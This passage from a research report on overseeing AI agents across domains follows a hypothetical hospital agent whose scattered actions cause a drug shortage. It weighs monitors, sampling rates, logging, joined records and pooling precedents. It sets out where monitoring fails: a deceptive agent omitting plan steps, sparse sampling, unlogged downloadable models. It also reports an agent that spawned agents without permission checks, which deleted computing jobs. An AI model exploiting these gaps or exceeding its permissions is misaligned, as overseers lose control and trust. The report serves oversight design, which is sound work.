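Even then, the interaction summaries might lose what connects the parts.

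| The agent's work | A plausible summary | What the monitor would need later |
|---|---|---|
| Revises protocols | Updates treatment guidance to match trial results | The active ingredient and the number of patients who switch |
| Signs supply contracts | Secures a heavily used medicine | The quantity, and whether the price is fixed |
| Takes financial positions | Hedges the cost of a medicine | The size of the positions compared with purchases still at market price |
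| Ranks research proposals | Puts the strongest proposals first | Which of the low-ranked projects could replace the medicine |

A monitor without medical knowledge would probably miss the link between the research and the AI's other activities, because a proposal may describe a compound or a biological mechanism without naming the medicine it could replace. A monitor without financial knowledge would accept the word "hedge" and not check whether the supply contracts fix the price. If they do, the positions are a bet.

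Current language models know a good deal about both subjects, so the harder problem may be deciding what to keep in a summary. The size of a hedge looks like a minor detail to a model summarising one trade. Anthropic's completeness check doesn't show whether summaries keep such details, because the raters asked whether each summary covered what was important in its own interaction, not what would become important alongside other interactions.

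Experts in each domain could tell the summariser which details to keep, such as ingredients, quantities and price terms. Sumers and colleagues were already extending the method to hacking and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where specialists would review the patterns. The summaries would still lack an essential fact, the share of the national supply the group was buying, because the agent's records need not include it. The harm tier might also be wrong, because the instruction to flag unlisted harms applies to overt ones, and this plan looks like careful management.

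### Patterns across many users

Anthropic's Clio system covers far more people in less depth. According to Sumers and colleagues, it summarises interactions and clusters them, which gives a broad view of how people use Claude.

Clustering suits the case of the twenty medium-sized hospital groups whose agents all favoured one drug. No single group's records would look odd, but a fast-growing cluster of protocol changes favouring that drug might. Clustering works badly for the original hospital group, because it puts similar things together and the parts of a cross-domain plan are dissimilar. The protocol would be grouped with other protocols and the hedge with other hedges, and nothing would show that one agent had produced both. A monitor could use clusters to notice unusual demand for a drug and then read the accounts behind it in depth.

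### How accurate are the monitors?

In an independent test, *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CUAHarm, a set of 104 harmful tasks. Half require an agent to do damage on a computer, for instance by disabling a firewall or adding a hidden administrator account. The rest are common malicious requests, such as writing fake news. The researchers ran agents on these tasks in an isolated environment and used four language models as monitors.

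The monitors' average accuracy was 77%. Agents' actions were much harder for them to judge than a chatbot's harmful answers. Access to the agent's reasoning helped a little, and hierarchical summarization improved performance by up to 13%. Tian and colleagues still call monitoring unreliable.

The monitors were Claude and GPT models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But the agents they monitored mostly finished within ten steps, worked on one computer, and had openly harmful instructions. The hospital group's monitor would have to review a year of records from several domains, with no harmful instruction to find.

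The evidence from 2026 concerns monitors in actual use and is harder to quantify. OpenAI's replay test, for instance, gave no detection rate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, relays two findings from Anthropic. The first is that Anthropic caught several attacks on its customers through stolen accounts only because it looked across many requests over time. The second is that a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

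### How much does a developer actually read?

Accuracy matters only for the traffic that a monitor reads. ai.rud.is lists the coverage that Anthropic reported for its own staff's and systems' use of Claude, which is separate from customers' use:

| Anthropic's internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Extended-reasoning responses in common agent software | Response only | All |
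| Extended-reasoning responses that involve tools | Response only | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Request and response | 25% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | Request and response | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Request and response | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A further stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 trajectories a week for researchers to read. According to the commentary, the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in the traffic with 0.2% coverage.

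Reading a random sample of interactions can work well against behaviour that repeats, but it works very badly when a plan shows only in a combination of interactions. If an agent does something forbidden 1,000 times and a monitor reads a random 0.2% of interactions, the monitor has about an 86% chance of seeing at least one example. Now suppose a plan is visible only when three particular interactions are read together. A monitor that reads a random 25% of interactions has a 58% chance of seeing at least one of the three, but only a 1.6% chance (0.25³) of seeing them all. At 0.2%, the chance of seeing all three is eight in a billion. A cross-domain monitor with a limited budget would therefore do better to choose a few agents or organisations at random and read everything they did.

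Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal work by agents that use its most advanced models, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a public measure of how well developers oversee their agents' actions.

Some gaps were unrelated to sampling. ai.rud.is describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee's agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff noticed the problem because jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

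In another case, one setting switched off both a classifier for biological weapons and the log of what it would have flagged. This lasted eleven months and affected about 133 million exchanges with some 50,000 contractors. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations with a newer model and found no worrying misuse. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly feeding a monitor a known violation to check that the monitor still flags it. An organisation could test a cross-domain monitor the same way, by planting pieces of an invented plan in several departments' records.

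Stored transcripts let a developer review an AI's past actions, though perhaps late. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for closer examination. Anthropic did not find an incident from January until August.

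Outsiders have done little to verify the coverage figures. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the part of the report that contains them, but it relies solely on Anthropic's own report, and the reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

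### Reviewing the plan before the agent acts

A reviewer could instead ask the agent for its plan and decide whether to approve it before work begins. Reviewing the whole plan, rather than single sensitive actions, would cover the goal, the steps and the likely side effects. It could also prevent harm that is too fast or too permanent for a monitor to deal with afterwards. If a pharmacist and a treasurer saw the hospital group's protocols, contracts, positions and research rankings on one page, they would probably ask what would happen to the supply of the medicine.

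However, such a page may not exist. In January the agent's task was only to review the protocols, and an honest, complete plan for that task would not mention contracts that nobody had yet thought of. If nobody intended the shortage, the plan would not list it as a side effect either. An agent that did intend the shortage could leave a step out of the plan or make it sound harmless.

Agents also change their plans as they work. The agents with the shared notebook did so in the middle of an experiment. The reviewer could insist on approving every change, but an agent might change its plan many times a day, and a busy reviewer would soon approve changes without reading them.

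A trajectory monitor might be more workable if it compared the agent's actions with the approved plan and required new approval only after a large departure, such as a first trade by an agent whose plan covered only purchasing. This could detect an agent that drifts into a new domain. It would be less useful to the hospital group, which had given its agent clinical, financial and research work from the start.

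## What would have to be logged, and how could the logs be joined?

A monitor can connect the hospital group's protocols with its trades only if someone recorded both and the records share some detail. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three measures that could help: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. One reason it gives for them is that a single agent may provide services that different agencies regulate, such as legal and financial advice.

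An agent identifier is a label that lets outsiders tell which AI agent, and which responsible party, took an action. The company that runs the agent would attach the identifier, perhaps as a line of text at the start of each request the agent sends to a bank. Real-time monitoring checks the agent's behaviour as it happens and can block it. The company and the providers of outside tools, such as the bank, could each monitor the agent this way and keep activity logs, which Chan and colleagues call action logs, of what passes through their own systems.

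Real-time monitoring doesn't require storing data, which appeals to business customers with confidential information. But a monitor that keeps no records can't compare a trade in March with a protocol from January, so overseers need logs to find a plan that unfolds slowly across domains.

A label can link a broker's records to a clinic's only if it identifies a particular agent. A label showing only that some AI was involved might make the broker more careful, but it wouldn't connect the records. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card" with details such as the agent's goals, its tools and the people responsible for it. If the hospital agent's card listed both a protocol editor and a trading account, a financial supervisor could learn from the card alone that the agent also rewrites treatment protocols.

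### Two log entries and how they join

Suppose the hospital group's agent is following one broad instruction, to reduce the cost of care and protect the budget from price swings. The table shows minimal log entries for a protocol change and a trade. M is the medicine, and the parent task is the larger job an action belongs to.

| Field | Protocol change | Trade | If the field is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
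| Time | 14 January, 10:32 | 9 March, 15:05 | Nobody can tell which came first |
| Agent identifier | HG-07 | HG-07 | The monitor has to search the work of every agent in the group |
| Responsible party | Hospital group, clinical office | Hospital group, finance office | Nobody knows whom to question |
| Tool | Protocol editor | Broker's order system | A real trade may look like a calculation about one |
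| Object | M, for 4,000 patients | Contract that gains if M's price rises | Nothing shows that both actions concern M |
| Stated purpose | Match new trial results | Hedge the cost of M | The monitor can't check the explanation against other entries |
| Parent task | 112, cost of care | 112, cost of care | Nothing shows that one instruction led to both actions |

The agent identifier and the parent task join these entries directly, but they would also join thousands of unrelated ones. Matching entries by object as well narrows the search. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent takes 2,000 clinical and 500 financial actions in a year. Without the object, a monitor would have to consider a million possible pairs. If the actions are spread evenly over 100 medicines and every entry records the medicine, only 10,000 pairs concern the same one.

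A finance director who hands out the plan in pieces would break some of these links. The tasks would have no common parent, and if he used a different agent for each, the identifiers would differ too. The monitor would then have to link the records by object and responsible party. A protocol change that listed the finance director as the responsible party would itself be a clue.

Matching objects takes preparation. A hospital may list M under a pharmacy code while a broker lists the contract under a reference number, so someone has to maintain a table of which contracts depend on which medicines. The table wouldn't help match research proposals that never name M.

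Some existing designs leave the object out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record of one agent's request to another, with identifiers for the workflow, the task, the task that called it and both agents. A monitor could use these to work out who delegated which task to whom. But the sample has no field for the object or the purpose, so M would appear only if someone also saved the task description, as the guide recommends. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, likewise treats identifiers, times and outcomes as insufficient without the content of the inputs and results.

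Engineers already join records this way for large online services. In distributed tracing, each customer request has a number that every program handling the request copies into its own log, so engineers can later collect the matching entries from many machines. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes similar tracing for agents, which would connect instructions, retrieved information, tool use and delegated tasks. For this to work across different systems, their operators would need a common format for events.

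### Who holds which part

| Party | What they can record | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts the model | Text sent to the model and its responses, including requests to use tools | What the group's staff and other software did with the responses |
| Hospital group, as deployer | The task, who set it, the tools and the results | The same model's work for other hospitals |
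| Bank or broker | The order and the account it came from | The protocols, and perhaps that an AI placed the order |
| Outside laboratory | The research request that reaches it | The contracts and trades |

Only the hospital group could join all these entries without asking anyone else for data. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this singular governance because one organisation governs every agent involved. They contrast it with federated governance, where several organisations agree on common rules, and with open environments that have no central authority. Each step away from singular governance leaves the deployer with less control. Even if each of the twenty hospital groups whose agents favoured one drug had a complete record of its own agent, nobody would have the combined record.

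If all twenty used one developer's hosted model, the developer could in principle compare their activity, but it might not have kept the data. Chan and colleagues reported that some cloud companies offered business customers a service without logs, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build agents that can record inputs, tool use, results and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. A record of rejected plans could be revealing if the hospital agent had considered keeping a second medicine in use and dropped the idea. Deployers would adapt the logging to their own circumstances and protect the logs. Where several agents work together, the operator of the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates them) would keep the records consistent across organisations.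 But a hospital and its broker may not share an orchestration layer, in which case nobody would be responsible for keeping their records consistent.

### The EU's logging duties

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, sets out these duties:

- Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the database searched.
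- Under Articles 19 and 26, developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law requires.
- Under Article 21, a competent authority can obtain the logs a developer controls by making a reasoned request. Deployers must cooperate with authorities under Article 26, but the article gives no equivalent general right to their logs.

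None of these articles requires a common format, an agent identifier that works across organisations, or a number for the parent task, so a company could comply with logs that nobody could match to another organisation's. Finance has a better model for joining records. Chan and colleagues point to the American commodities regulator, which collects identifying details from traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers.

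The hospital group would probably have to log only the high-risk part of its agent's work. Unless the system's purpose called for longer storage, it would have to keep those logs for only six months. If the plan took a year, the group could delete its January entries in July, well before the pharmacies ran out. Chan and colleagues warn that harm may appear only after an agent has stopped running, so its logs may have to be kept long afterward.

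These rules are not yet in force. The amended Act lets the European Commission limit developers' logging duties for AI in certain products if existing product-safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects.

### Attempts to connect the records

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should link three kinds of information about AI after its release: which applications and industries use a model, how people use those applications, and what incidents or wider effects follow. Companies that host models usually have the first kind, application developers usually have the second, and incident reports and surveys can supply the third. The paper compares this approach with that of the FDA, which links doctors'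 observations of individual patients to a drug's effects on the population and can then add a warning or withdraw the drug.

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by requesting figures such as the amount of AI use by industry and region, the purpose of requests, and how often applications use outside tools. These totals wouldn't reveal one hospital group's plan. They might help with the twenty groups if they showed that AI-assisted prescribing of one drug rose shortly before pharmacies reported a shortage, but industry-wide figures would be too coarse for that. The proposal also relies mostly on experience in other industries, where Stein and colleagues describe monitoring as at least partly effective.

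The 2026 survey of twenty jurisdictions lists no duty to combine incident reports, which suggests that few of those governments have adopted the idea.

Work on technical standards is at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues outlined a possible NIST project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It would adapt existing identity standards to agents, including OAuth, which controls what a program may do on a person's behalf. The project would link each action to an agent, and the agent to a human user. Booth and colleagues also ask how to make agents log their actions and intentions in a form that nobody can secretly alter. They would begin with agents inside a single enterprise, which suits the hospital group, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later.

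The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In a post based on the comments, NIST adds that many of the difficulties have troubled identity systems for decades. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments in mid-November, with a draft project description yet to come. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

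*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) goes further and proposes a registry that gives every agent a lasting identifier, tied to its model version and settings. Each log entry would include the identifier. The registry would need a rule for deciding when a new agent counts as continuing an old one, as when one agent inherited another's notes in the Hugging Face incident. Chan and colleagues suggest combining the logs in such cases.

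### What the logs would still miss

Anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloadable model without an outside company seeing its inputs and outputs. Stein and colleagues point out that governments would struggle to collect data from many small, scattered operators. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could watch for very large operations, and that banks and other services could refuse requests from agents without identifiers. An agent could avoid being refused by using a bank's website as a person would. The broker would still have a record of the hospital group's trades, but might think a human had placed them.

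Investigators can sometimes trace an agent that has no identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes that they plant a secret selection of distinctive items in material the agent will read and note the time. They then ask each AI company to search the sessions active around that time, with a margin for delays and inaccurate clocks. The company returns the sessions that contain at least a set number of the items. This could identify an agent that is still active and uses a participating company's model, but it couldn't show who placed a trade months earlier, before anything was planted for the agent to read.

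Several agents may also share one task. A parent-task number links their logs if each agent passes it on, but Chan and colleagues note that investigators have no reliable way to tell when one agent has created another. Agents can also cooperate without delegating tasks, as they did through the message board in the Hugging Face incident. A log would therefore need to record what each agent read from and wrote to shared files, as well as the tasks it received.

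An agent or a dishonest employee might also alter the log. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a common defence based on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. Each entry includes the hash of the one before. If eᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the hash function, then hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁). Changing entry 50 therefore changes h₅₀, which no longer matches the copy in entry 51. The organisation also signs every entry with a secret key.

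An organisation that controls its own key could still recalculate and re-sign every entry from 50 onwards. To prevent this, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends anchoring the log to a separate ledger, so that an outsider can compare the codes. No such method reveals an action that was never logged. The ATI design also stores only a hash of the instructions sent to each tool. An auditor with the original order could confirm that it matches, but a cross-domain monitor searching the log for M would find nothing.

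Storage costs depend mostly on how much content the log keeps. If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day, minimal entries of 500 bytes each would fill about 0.9 gigabytes a year, which costs almost nothing to store. If the group also kept a megabyte of text for every action, it would need about 1.8 terabytes a year for that one agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that the links showing which information led to which action are the most expensive part to record and search at scale. A deployer could keep the minimal entries for years and the full text for months, as long as the minimal entries name the medicine.

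## Does pooling records find what separate overseers miss?

Pooling records is worth the effort only if someone who reads them together notices more than separate overseers would. To test this directly, researchers could give some reviewers an AI agent's records from one domain each, give others the pooled records, and compare what the two groups catch. Nobody appears to have published such a trial. The nearest evidence comes from banking, medicine, share trading and policing, where people have pooled records about humans or simulated doing so. The results range from clear gains to almost none.

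### Simulated money laundering

Money launderers hide the origin of criminal money, often by moving it through accounts at several banks. Each bank watches its own customers, so it may see only that some money arrives and soon leaves.

*Project Aurora* (2023) tested how much a wider view of payments would help detect money laundering. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, generated two months of artificial payments among 155,250 people and businesses, with accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries. It then planted laundering schemes in the data. In a typical scheme, money spread from one account through layers of others and came back together at the end, with middlemen taking a small cut at each step.

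The team ran five detection methods on three views of the data: one institution's payments, one country's payments, and the payments of all six countries. One method applied fixed rules, as many banks do, and the other four used machine learning.

At a single institution, fixed rules found at most 25% of the launderers, and machine learning found more than twice as many. With records from all six countries, the best method found about 80%. Compared with fixed rules at a single institution, machine learning raised about 40% fewer false alarms with one institution's records and about 75% fewer with a whole country's.

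The BIS Innovation Hub claims on its *Project Aurora* web page that joint monitoring could detect up to three times as much laundering with up to 80% fewer false alarms. But this compares machine learning on pooled records with fixed rules on separate ones, so any bank could get part of the gain by replacing its software. If machine learning finds just over half of the launderers at one institution and 80% across six countries, pooling increases the number found by a factor of about 1.6 at most. For every 100 false alarms under the fixed rules, machine learning raises about 60 at one institution and about 25 with records pooled nationally, so pooling still brings a large benefit by removing more than half of the false alarms that remain.

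The benefit also depended on the method. A simple statistical model and a program that looks for unusual accounts improved only slightly with more data, though the hub's staff had not tuned either one. A graph neural network, which learns from the pattern of payments between accounts, improved the most. A monitor that examines records one at a time may gain little from pooling them.

In another arrangement, the institutions kept their records private and shared only what their models had learned. This approach found a little under 70% of the launderers but could miss the links between them. It cut false alarms by only 40%, about as much as machine learning did at a single institution. The evidence of a cross-domain plan lies in the links between its parts, so sharing only what models have learned would be a poor substitute for pooling records.

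All of these figures come from synthetic data in which every institution used the same format and no fields were missing. No scheme lasted more than 14 days. The models learned from labelled examples of laundering, and the laundering patterns did not change. The test therefore measures how well a monitor finds schemes that its designers knew how to describe. The BIS Innovation Hub says pilots with real data are crucial, and in July 2025 it was only beginning a second phase that would include them.

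Aurora also pooled only payment records. To catch criminals who launder money by overpricing or underpricing traded goods, investigators may also need invoices, shipping records and price indices. Aurora didn't test that problem, which is much closer to the hospital group's.

### When everyone gets the same number of alerts

*Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, made a fairer comparison. Its artificial data covered a year of payments in one country, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. Every monitor flagged exactly 1% of accounts, so none could look better by raising more alarms.

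Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts. The payment system working alone found 39%. It saw payments between all the banks but had less information about each account. When the banks added the payment system's findings to their own, they found 12% more illicit accounts, which would raise their share from 44% to about 49%.

This gain is much smaller than Aurora's headline suggests, probably because Hertha held the number of alerts constant and covered a single country. The gain also varied by scheme. The project's staff kept three of the ten types out of the training data to test the monitors on something new, and for those three the payment system's findings improved detection by 26%. For some complex schemes that used many accounts at different banks, the findings doubled detection accuracy. These two results are the most encouraging in either project because a cross-domain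 plan by an AI agent would probably be both complex and new.

But Hertha's monitors needed confirmed past cases to learn from and steady feedback from the banks about which alerts had been right. Methods without past cases did far worse. Nobody has a collection of confirmed cross-domain plans by AI agents. An organisation could train its monitor on plans it had planted, but the monitor would learn to find the sort of plan the organisation's staff could think of.

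The comparison between 39% and 44% also bears on how a cross-domain monitor should work with existing regulators. In Hertha, the payment system worked best as a source of tips for banks that knew their customers. A monitor that linked the hospital group's protocols to its trades might likewise work best by passing them to a pharmacist and a financial supervisor.

### The Dutch banks' joint monitor

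In July 2020, five Dutch banks set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to pool real payment records and look for unusual patterns that no bank could see alone. According to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*, the five together handled 9.8 billion payments a year. An estimated €16 billion of criminal money is laundered in the Netherlands each year (AML Intelligence, 2023).

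As of 2023, TMNL covered only payments by businesses. The banks sent it the time, destination and value of each payment, after replacing company names, registration numbers and account numbers with codes. The banks also kept running their own monitoring systems, so TMNL was an extra expense.

It is much less clear how many launderers TMNL caught. Siegers, in *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, presents it as a successful collaboration with lessons for other countries, but he was its chief executive. TMNL's design also made success hard to measure. Under the plan that ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* described in 2020, TMNL would send alerts to the banks, and each bank would investigate the alerts it received and decide alone whether to report anything to the authorities. To obey privacy rules and avoid tipping off suspects, the banks would not tell TMNL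 what they had found.

If TMNL kept to that plan, it lacked the feedback that Hertha's monitors needed. The plan also sent the decision back to separate reviewers. Two banks could each investigate their half of a scheme, find it unremarkable and close the case, even though a joint monitor had connected the halves. The same could happen if a cross-domain monitor sent the hospital group's hedge to the finance office and its protocols to the clinical committee, unless each alert explained how the two were connected.

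TMNL was opening to more banks in November 2023, but a few months later its legal basis was in doubt. Mondaq's *Joint Approach To Money Laundering By Dutch Banks Under Fire!* (2024) explains that a new EU regulation allows banks to share such data only about high-risk customers, whereas TMNL collected data on all kinds of customers. Critics, including the Dutch Council of State, had called the scheme a dragnet. The article is unsympathetic to TMNL and comes from a consultancy that sells compliance advice, but O'Donoghue (2024) gives the same basic reason for TMNL's closure in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*. In July 2024 the banks decided to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the regulation, and said they would explore a model that complied.

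The closure is therefore no evidence that joint monitoring failed to find launderers. But the new restriction could make it fail. Each bank judges a customer's risk largely from its own information, so a launderer who looks ordinary at every bank may be rated low-risk by all of them and never enter the pool. A rule that let overseers pool records only about AI agents already under suspicion would leave out the hospital group's agent for the same reason.

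### Prescriptions for painkillers

American states have pooled medical records for longer, and economists have measured the effects on real patients. Pharmacies report each opioid prescription they fill to a state database called a prescription drug monitoring programme. Someone who gets painkillers from six doctors may seem like an ordinary patient to each of them, but the database lists the six prescriptions together.

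*The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) used insurance records of older and disabled Americans to compare states with different rules on prescription databases. The databases had no measurable effect where doctors were free to ignore them. Where the law required doctors to check them, the share of patients who got opioids from five or more doctors fell by 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by over 15%. The effect was stronger where doctors had to check in most circumstances than where they had to check only when suspicious.

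This is some of the best evidence that pooling can work outside a simulation, but it also suggests that pooling records on AI may not help if overseers check them only when they are suspicious. The hospital group's reviewers were never suspicious, so they would probably never have opened a pooled record if they had been left to consult it when something worried them.

Fewer visits to multiple doctors did not reliably mean fewer deaths. A review by Fink and colleagues (2018) in *Annals of Internal Medicine* found only weak evidence that the databases reduced fatal overdoses. Three of the six studies that looked at heroin overdoses found an increase after a state introduced its database. Kim (2021), in the *Journal of Health Economics*, also found that heroin deaths rose after states made the checks compulsory. Some patients who could no longer get pills seem to have turned to heroin, which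 is more dangerous and doesn't appear in pharmacy records. People who want to misuse an AI agent can similarly avoid being recorded by using a downloadable model.

The databases also harm patients by wrongly marking them as risky. In *Wired*, Szalavitz (2021) describes a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease. A hospital stopped giving her opioids, and her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient because of a high risk score calculated from the pooled records. She worked out that the score included sedatives and painkillers that vets had prescribed for her sick dogs, which pharmacies had recorded under her name. The database had joined the records as designed, but the name on them did not show who was taking the drugs. An AI agent's log could be misleading in the same way if several departments shared one agent identifier.

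### Rebuilding the Flash Crash

When trading programs sent American share prices plunging on 6 May 2010, regulators had no single record of what had happened. Their staff had to gather data from many exchanges and firms, and they published their main findings almost five months later, on 30 September. They attributed the fall to an investment company's program, which sold 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion without regard to price, and to the reactions of other fast traders. The findings did not mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom American prosecutors charged in 2015 with manipulating the same futures market that day by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

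In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, ordered exchanges and brokers to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. It records every order, change, cancellation and trade in American shares and share options, with a code for the customer behind each one. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. It now receives hundreds of billions of records a day and costs more than $200 million a year to run, several times the SEC's original estimate.

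Pooling records has helped find at least one scheme that separate overseers had missed. In December 2022 the SEC accused a trader at a large asset manager of telling an associate about big orders before he placed them. The associate bought or sold first, then reversed the trade when the order moved the price. The SEC put their profits at $47 million over several years, and the trader later went to prison. The associate's broker saw a customer who profited from short-term trades, and the asset manager saw its own orders go through. SEC staff used the audit trail to connect the two. They knew what sort of coincidence to look for, and it happened repeatedly.

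But the audit trail would still show only part of another Flash Crash. Regulators created it in response to the 2010 crash, which began in futures and spread to stocks, but it doesn't cover futures, which a different American regulator oversees. It might also miss the hospital group's positions, since a company that wants to hedge the cost of goods often uses futures or a private contract with a bank.

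The audit trail has also been disputed for much of its existence. Opponents objected to a government-supervised database of every investor's trades, and the SEC gave up collecting social security numbers in 2020. In 2024 investors sued, arguing that the collection was an unlawful search. In February 2025 the SEC excused brokers from reporting most customers' names, addresses and years of birth, although the customer codes remained. That July a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding order because the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass the whole cost to brokers. The court didn't decide whether the database was lawful.

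Regulators may have lost little when they backed down on collecting customers' names. To notice that one account regularly trades just before another, they need a stable code for each customer, and they can ask the broker for a name once they have grounds for suspicion. Someone pooling logs of AI agents could work the same way, using each agent's identifier as the code.

### Fusion centres

The fusion centres that American states and cities set up after September 2001 are the least encouraging case. In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee published *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*, the results of a two-year investigation.

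The subcommittee's staff examined 13 months of reporting to the federal government. Officials had drafted 610 reports and cancelled 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules that protect civil liberties. Of the 386 unclassified reports the staff reviewed, 94 had some connection to possible terrorism. The subcommittee found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. The Department of Homeland Security could not say exactly what it had spent on the centres, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

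Pooling records can create false links between events. In November 2011, the Illinois fusion centre reported that Russian hackers had broken into a local water system and destroyed a pump. A pump had failed, and the system's logs showed a login from Russia. But the login was about five months old and came from a contractor who had connected at the utility's request while on holiday there. His name was in the log beside the Russian address, so one phone call to him would have explained the login.

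The department called the subcommittee's findings out of date and misleading. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the full committee, also rejected the central conclusion. The centres' defenders pointed out that much of their work concerned ordinary crime and emergencies, and that they also passed federal warnings to local police. Neither activity would show up in reports sent to Washington. The defenders also cited cases in which a centre had assisted a federal terrorism investigation. These are fair objections to a verdict on all the centres' work, but they are a weaker defence of pooling as a way to discover plots, because helping to investigate a known suspect is different from finding an unknown one.

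### Why some pools worked better

| Pool | What its users looked for | What joined the records | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora and Hertha (simulated) | Money that splits up and comes together again | Account identifiers | The bank that holds the account |
| TMNL | Unusual payments across banks | Coded company and account numbers | Each bank, on its own part |
| Prescription databases | One patient with many doctors or pharmacies | The patient's name and date of birth | The doctor about to prescribe |
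| Consolidated Audit Trail | Suspicious timing, such as one account trading ahead of another | A customer code | The SEC |
| Fusion centres | Anything that might concern terrorism | Often a judgement that two facts were related | Usually another agency |

The prescription databases and the audit trail have performed best on real data, and each has a narrow pattern to look for, a reliable way to match records and a user who can act on a match. The fusion centres usually had none of these features. TMNL may have had the first two, but its alerts went to banks that could each act on only part of a scheme. A handful of cases from different fields can't prove that these features explain the difference in results. Fusion centres also had a harder task, since terrorist plots are far rarer than patients with several doctors.

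Records of AI agents should be easier to match reliably than records of people, because software can attach the same identifier to every action an agent takes. A deployer can also give someone the authority to pause an agent much more easily than the police can arrest a suspect.

The difficult part is knowing what pattern to look for. Doctors knew that patients who misuse opioids often visit several prescribers, and the SEC knew how people trade ahead of large orders, but nobody had described such a pattern for the hospital group's plan. Like the fusion centres, a monitor told to look for anything suspicious across medicine and finance would have a great many pairs of facts and no good way to tell which belonged together. It would have a better chance with a list of specific questions that experts from both fields had agreed in advance, such as whether an agent that can raise demand for a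 product also stands to gain from a change in its price.

Researchers could test such a list with fairly few resources before anyone built a large pool, and Hertha is a good model for the test. They could simulate a year of an organisation's work by AI agents, plant a few harmful plans among many harmless ones, and allow separate reviewers and a cross-domain monitor the same number of alerts. One team should write the plans and another the questions, so that the monitor can't succeed merely because its designers also wrote the plans.

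## How many false alarms would a pooled monitor raise?

In Project Hertha, every monitor raised the same number of alerts. In practice, the number depends mostly on how often the monitor flags harmless work. Nearly everything AI agents do is presumably harmless, so even a very accurate monitor could raise more false alarms than its reviewers can handle.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pooled monitor examines 10 million task histories a month. A task history is an agent's trajectory on one task, joined to any related records from other domains. Ten of these histories belong to dangerous plans. What reviewers receive depends on three rates:

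- The base rate, p, is the share of histories that really are dangerous, here one in a million.
- The detection rate, d, is the share of dangerous histories that the monitor flags, here 90%.
- The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless histories that the monitor wrongly flags, here 0.1%.

The monitor correctly flags nine histories. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,990 harmless ones, or about 10,000. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is therefore 9 in 10,009, or about 0.09%. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

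precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

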